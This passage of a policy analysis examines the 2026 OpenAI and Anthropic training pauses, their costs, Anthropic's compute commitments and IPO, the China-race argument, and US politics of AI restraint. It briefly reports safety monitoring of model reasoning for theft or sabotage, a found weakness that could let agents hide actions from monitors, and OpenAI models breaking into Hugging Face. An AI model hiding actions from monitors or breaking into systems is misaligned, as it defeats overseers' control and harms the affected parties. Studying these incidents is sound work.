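OpenAI's figures cover only the reinforcement-learning workloads that it analysed. The chips that left those workloads in July could have gone to customers or other research, or sat idle. None of the company's three statements from August and September mentions moving chips to customers, raising usage limits or cutting prices because of the pause. During the September pause, OpenAI used some compute to have AI agents search its research systems for weaknesses. Business Standard describes the amount used for this as vast but gives no figure.

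Anthropic published no compute figures for its pauses. It cut prices that summer, but it was also renting more chips, so the price cuts are not evidence that it moved chips from training to serving customers.

A developer has a strong reason to find a use for its chips. Anthropic's compute cost about $108 million a day in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went to uses other than serving outside users, as in the first half of the year, leaving those chips idle for two weeks would waste about $1 billion. For comparison, experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on the compute it used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

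### How long the delay was

OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no number for either. The hold delayed the largest run by 39 days if it would otherwise have started on 20 July, and by less if OpenAI had planned to start it later. The effect on Astra's release is just as uncertain, because OpenAI had not announced a date. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the release on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted. OpenAI had been holding back the larger runs for future versions of Astra, so any delay to those runs should affect later models.

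Other research continued. OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. This average could have risen even if fewer people ran experiments, and the company also had more chips than before. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with a general halt.

Under Gan's delay equation, a laboratory that stopped all capability research for the first two weeks of the model's 18-month period would finish only about five days late. Neither company stopped all its research, so by this measure the two-week pause had an even smaller effect.

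The safeguards that remain after a pause could cause a longer delay than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs of theft or sabotage, uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If such inference makes up half of a laboratory's capability research, monitoring would raise the compute needed for a given amount of research by 10%. In Gan's equation, that would delay the end of the period by about 16 days, three times the delay caused by the complete two-week stop. The delay would be shorter if the laboratory diverted chips from serving customers, or if monitoring came to need less compute.

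Pausing has also become part of OpenAI's daily procedure. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. These stops could be frequent without slowing research much.

The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of how a year-long pause would go. A developer that pauses for a few weeks does not have to cancel chip orders or persuade investors to fund research that is on hold. Both companies also had specific faults to fix, so they could expect to restart soon. A company that stopped because nobody knew how to control a stronger model would not know when it could restart.

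### Rivals and revenue during the pauses

The two companies' summer pauses overlapped, so neither left the other free to pull ahead. Each company paused because of its own incidents, but the effect on competition was somewhat like that of a joint slowdown. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, shortly before OpenAI released Astra. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that Fable 5.1 had probably finished training well before its release, and that Anthropic had spent the last weeks clearing it for customers. A developer can therefore keep releasing new models for some time after it stops training, so someone counting releases would not notice a short pause.

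Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause in September. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began, and a month later thezvi considered it clearly the best model available. The pause can't explain that lead, since Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on Opus 5.5 beforehand. But when a company pauses alone, its customers can switch to a competitor's newer model while its own researchers wait.

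There is no clear sign that the pauses reduced either company's sales. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter than in the second, but thezvi attributes this mainly to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and to Astra's quality. thezvi also judges that Anthropic struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI. Current revenue comes from existing models, so a few weeks of lost research would affect sales later, if at all.

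### Pausing without a pledge

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The promise had never been fully binding, because the old policy let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

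The new policy relies more on public reporting. Anthropic publishes safety goals, reports on whether it has met them, and releases a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments" but accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

Five months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training anyway. The company evidently did not need a promise to pause for a few weeks when it could use the time to repair a known fault. A promise would matter more if a danger had no quick repair and rivals kept going, and Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company would not slow down alone in that case. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow frontier research only as part of an industry-wide effort.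 Anthropic's August statement similarly distinguishes choosing safety over speed within one company from coordinating across the field, which the company wants to happen through a lawful and verifiable mechanism.

OpenAI's case is stronger evidence for written rules. Its safety policy had defined the Critical level before Astra seemed likely to reach it, and the company restricted the model the same day. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing should mean that laboratories take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) casts doubt on whether they will take enough time under market pressure.

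OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that tests AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

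Other companies also did not know promptly when OpenAI had restarted. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on its public statements, would have waited 22 days too long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of secrecy can break a joint slowdown, though here OpenAI disclosed the restart itself.

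## Political and financial limits on restraint

Anthropic has promised to pay for far more computing than it uses today, and its suppliers and investors are counting on that growth. The contracts make it pay for chips, but it can use them for research or for customers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is therefore only partly right that this money is one of the main obstacles to restraint because investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down.

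### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. News organisations therefore made their own estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares estimates by Reuters and MarketWatch, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports a third, by Fortune.

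| Figure | Published by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518bn | Reuters, September | Spending expected over a decade, from a confidential draft |
| $542bn to $567bn | Fortune | $417bn of agreements plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| Up to $807bn | MarketWatch, October | Commitments and possible spending, on differing terms |
| $895.4bn | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases |
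| $900.9bn | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

MarketWatch's figure is higher than Reuters' mainly because it includes money that Anthropic may never owe. Anthropic's own total, which runs to 2045, is higher still, yet it leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that the company may pay under arrangements with no fixed amount.

Reuters reported that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion or would owe it however little computing it used. That is roughly $414 billion. Under the agreements in the November filing, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic must pay Amazon for any shortfall in its minimum spending by April 2036, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach (Mint, *Why Anthropic could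 owe Amazon $110 b*). But the cloud companies are paid only as they deliver the capacity, so Anthropic pays later if a data centre is late.

### Whether Anthropic could afford to slow down

Anthropic is due to pay $70.7 billion of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equal to $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that rate, the first year's payments would slightly exceed it. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, payments would average about $117 billion a year, 72% more than revenue.

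Through 2030, the gap would be about $163 billion, not counting wages, partner fees and any computing outside these contracts. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in June and raised about $105 billion more in November, so it could survive a year or two without growth, but probably not many more unless it found new investors or renegotiated its contracts. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, which leaves some room for growth to fall short of expectations.

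Anthropic's revenue could still grow under a limit on research, because the company could use the same chips to serve more customers, cutting prices if necessary. The contracts make leaving chips idle expensive, but moving them from research to customers would cost much less.

That reply is weaker if Anthropic slows down alone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills stay fixed. If a rival released a much better model, Anthropic could have more chips than its remaining customers need. If every developer were under a limit, customers would have less reason to switch. This helps explain why Anthropic, in its prospectus, supports slowing down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

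### Who would lose money

Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, counting only shares already issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. If a slowdown cut that by a fifth, shareholders would lose about $260 billion, much more than the company's computing bill for the coming year.

Many people would share that loss. The seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic, and thousands of current and former employees have become millionaires on paper. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. People with retirement savings in those funds would then lose money too. If the danger is real, the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe would be larger than these losses, but they are uncertain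 and spread across everyone, so each person has less reason to lobby for them.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Amazon has put $13 billion into the company, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Amazon has also agreed to lend or otherwise provide up to $15 billion, in instalments that Anthropic receives when it reaches set amounts of computing capacity. If Anthropic stopped expanding, it could lose access to some of that money.

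These suppliers stand to lose more from suppressing frontier development than from a shift toward deployment. Amazon would collect its $110 billion whether Anthropic used the chips to train Claude or to answer customers' questions. It would lose out if slower progress reduced future orders, but it has no direct reason to care what share of the computing goes to research.

Outside shareholders also have limited power to make Anthropic speed up. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that its status as a public benefit corporation requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and the responsible development of AI. The law therefore gives its directors room to put safety ahead of profit, but the company would still need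 investors' money to build the next data centres.

Investors had some warning of political risk. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* mentions worries about a regulatory crackdown by the next Congress. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. The shares still sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Buyers apparently did not expect strict limits soon, or thought Anthropic would do well under them.

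### The argument from rivalry with China

The most common political argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. It has four premises.

1. Advanced AI can give one country a large and lasting advantage over others.
2. The country with the best models will get that advantage.
3. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would overtake them.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers that slowing down would reduce.

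The extreme version of the first premise is that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. *counter considerations on ai arms races* treats this as a separate claim that needs its own defence. Lawfare objects that an AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, and that new weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them. AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, because a small lead might then grow before other countries could copy the technology.

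The second premise leaves out much of what makes a country powerful. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities matter, how large a lead would have to be, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* distinguishes leads in compute, models and applications. If applications matter most, moving chips from research to deployment could make the United States stronger.

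The third premise assumes that Chinese developers can keep their pace without American work to follow. ChinaTalk estimates that without that work they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice their present lag. It also considers a rule that delays releases without limiting research. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the two countries might not shrink.

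The fourth premise compares two dangers of unknown size. Suppose slowing down cut the chance of losing control of AI by five percentage points but raised the chance of a Chinese lead by ten. Slowing down would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than twice as bad as a Chinese lead. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength. But he agrees that the country cannot simply stop while China continues.

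### The case that the United States can afford pacing

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay published by the research group Forethought in October, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is its compute rather than its lead of a few months in models. Parrack puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. Other estimates range from about seven to sixteen times, partly because some compare whole countries and others compare the leading companies.

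A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. This speedup is roughly the square root of the compute ratio, as in Gan's model.

The American laboratory could then match its counterpart's pace with 29% of its present research compute. If both started with 64% of their compute in research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, the American one could cut its share to about 18%. A 15% cap would leave it slightly slower than the Chinese laboratory. These figures exclude what Chinese developers gain by following American ones. If that help also ended, a cap could set the American laboratory back less, relative to the Chinese one, than calculated here.

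The US advantage in deployment is larger. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI workers for companies and the armed forces. Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might cause little delay, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training, pauses and a cancelled release. It could also give companies time to protect their models from theft by spies, which could otherwise erase much of the lead overnight.

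Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. The 3.5-fold advantage is between individual laboratories, so three or four similar Chinese developers could erase it by pooling. The United States would still have far more compute in total, but rival companies would have to share chips or research to use that advantage. China would find pooling difficult too, because its companies use different kinds of chips and rent many of their best ones abroad.

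Another objection is that export controls could fail. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an estimate that the national advantage could range from 1.7-fold to 30-fold, depending on the controls. If a laboratory's advantage fell to 1.7-fold, it could give up only about 41% of its research compute, rather than 71%, before losing its edge in speed. So far the gap has been growing. The United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*.

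The last objection is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. It could speed up again, as AI Futures Project suggests, but only if it noticed in time that its lead was shrinking. Chinese developers seem to release new models quickly, which gives some warning, though they might stop once a model had military value. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

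Opponents of slowing down put more weight on how little time the United States has. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued that a lead of six to nine months means "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, China specialist Dan Wang accepts that the United States has about seven times China's compute but thinks Americans must overcome their fears of AI to pull ahead. He describes China as an engineering state and the United States as a lawyerly society. China has enormous electricity capacity and strong manufacturing, so it could add compute quickly if it solved its chip problem.

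Parrack's argument is fairly convincing for a slowdown of some months while China remains short of chips, but much weaker for one lasting many years. The compute lead also depends on export controls, which a president could relax, as Trump did for the H200.

Anthropic cites the rivalry with China as a reason to protect America's compute lead. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, it calls for tighter export controls and measures against distillation. It expects safety talks with China to be most likely to succeed if America keeps its advantage.

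### What company leaders and employees have asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to IFP, it asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. This is a weaker demand than an immediate pause, because the government would slow research only if necessary.

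Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei thought the need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow down, and that stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

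Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

No company committed to less research in these replies. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Amodei called for everyone to slow down together, so the release doesn't prove that he was insincere. But a company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown while it thinks one is unlikely.

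### The White House, China and the states

In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and its reported terms include no limit on research. The auditors could be useful later, because any cap would need people who know how to inspect a company's computing.

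Four days before the accord, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments. IFP recommends using the dialogue to agree on guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. An incident channel is much easier to agree on than a limit on research, since neither side has to give anything up, but the announcement weakens the claim that the two governments cannot discuss these dangers.

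Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. After the 2026 elections, campaign groups were still fighting over whether Congress should replace those laws with a single national system, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

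Overriding existing state laws would not speed up frontier research much, because those laws place little burden on the leading developers. It could have a larger effect later by preventing states from passing stricter laws.

Courts could also restrain frontier development. In November, nonprofits in California asked a court to bar several developers from building or deploying more capable systems, according to EconoTimes. A victory would suppress frontier development at those companies without a new law, but the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that the court has the power to order this.

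### Election spending and the November results

Two networks of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) campaigned over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules for AI | Light national rules |
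| Backers include | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63m | At least $54m |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate because of the candidates it chose, many of whom were running in safe seats. Before the vote, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes figures from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Most of the money went to primaries.

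The most expensive of these was for a congressional seat in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. Such spending can also influence politicians who never face it, if they decide that supporting AI regulation is too risky.

The AI industry's riskier campaign spending mostly failed in November. Two committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help.

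AI was far from the only reason for the losses. Democrats did well across the country, including in places where neither network spent much, so the results don't show how many votes AI decided. Some Democrats did campaign on it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents.

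The new Congress will be more willing to investigate AI companies and perhaps to regulate them. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A binding limit on research would therefore probably need his support or that of many Republicans.

### What voters think about AI

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit-poll result, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

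Neither question was about frontier research. Someone who expects harm may be thinking of lost jobs, fraud or electricity bills, and would not necessarily want developers to train fewer models. The second question combines AI with data centres, so the answers don't show whether people fear the technology or dislike having a data centre near their home.

Gallup asked about speed more directly in an older survey, from spring 2025. American adults chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% preferred the rules and 9% preferred speed. Gallup mentioned a benefit of slowing down but no drawback, such as higher prices or a smaller lead over China. Support for the rules would probably have been lower if it had mentioned one.

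The public therefore favours restraint but is not strongly committed to any particular policy. A politician could satisfy much of this demand with rules on children's chatbots or electricity prices, without limiting frontier research.

### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition to data centers is one of the few political forces that already restrict AI computing. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed by early 2025. Some of those projects could have gone ahead later or somewhere else, so the figure overstates the computing lost.

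Residents mostly object to data centres' noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic had promised in February to pay the full cost of grid upgrades for its data centres, though it was still working out how to apply this to existing leased sites. Such promises could reduce opposition and allow more construction.

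Blocking a data centre reduces the computing available for both research and customers, so it restrains both without shifting the balance toward deployment. It could increase the share going to research if a company short of chips chose to protect its research, as Anthropic largely did in early 2026. People who want less frontier research and more deployment would therefore get only the first from a local ban.

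But local opposition to data centres could also make an inference subsidy more effective at restraining research, while leaving customers with less of the benefit. In the worked model, such a subsidy restrains research only when chips are scarce.

### Which limits a government could change

| Limit on restraint | Kind | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for contracted computing | Economic | Renegotiation, late delivery or expiry, as late as 2045 |
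| Customers who would leave a slower company | Economic | A limit on every major developer |
| Cheaper training over time | Physical | Limits that tighten as methods improve |
| Chinese progress | Partly political | Chip controls, protection against copying, or an agreement |
| No binding federal limit | Political | A new law, or a president who wants one |
| Federal challenges to state laws | Political | Congress and the courts |

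A president who wanted to slow AI development would still face the economic limits, but the government could choose a policy that fits them. A cap on training that lets companies use their chips to serve customers would leave most of the contracts intact, unlike an order to switch the chips off. The government could also compensate suppliers for cancelled orders, although covering even a tenth of Anthropic's commitments would cost about $90 billion.

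The political limits can change faster. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, less than two months after its models broke into Hugging Face, and a more damaging incident could persuade politicians who now oppose restraint. Restraint could also become harder to pass if a Chinese company took the lead, or if AI shares became so important to household savings that no party wanted to risk a fall in their price.
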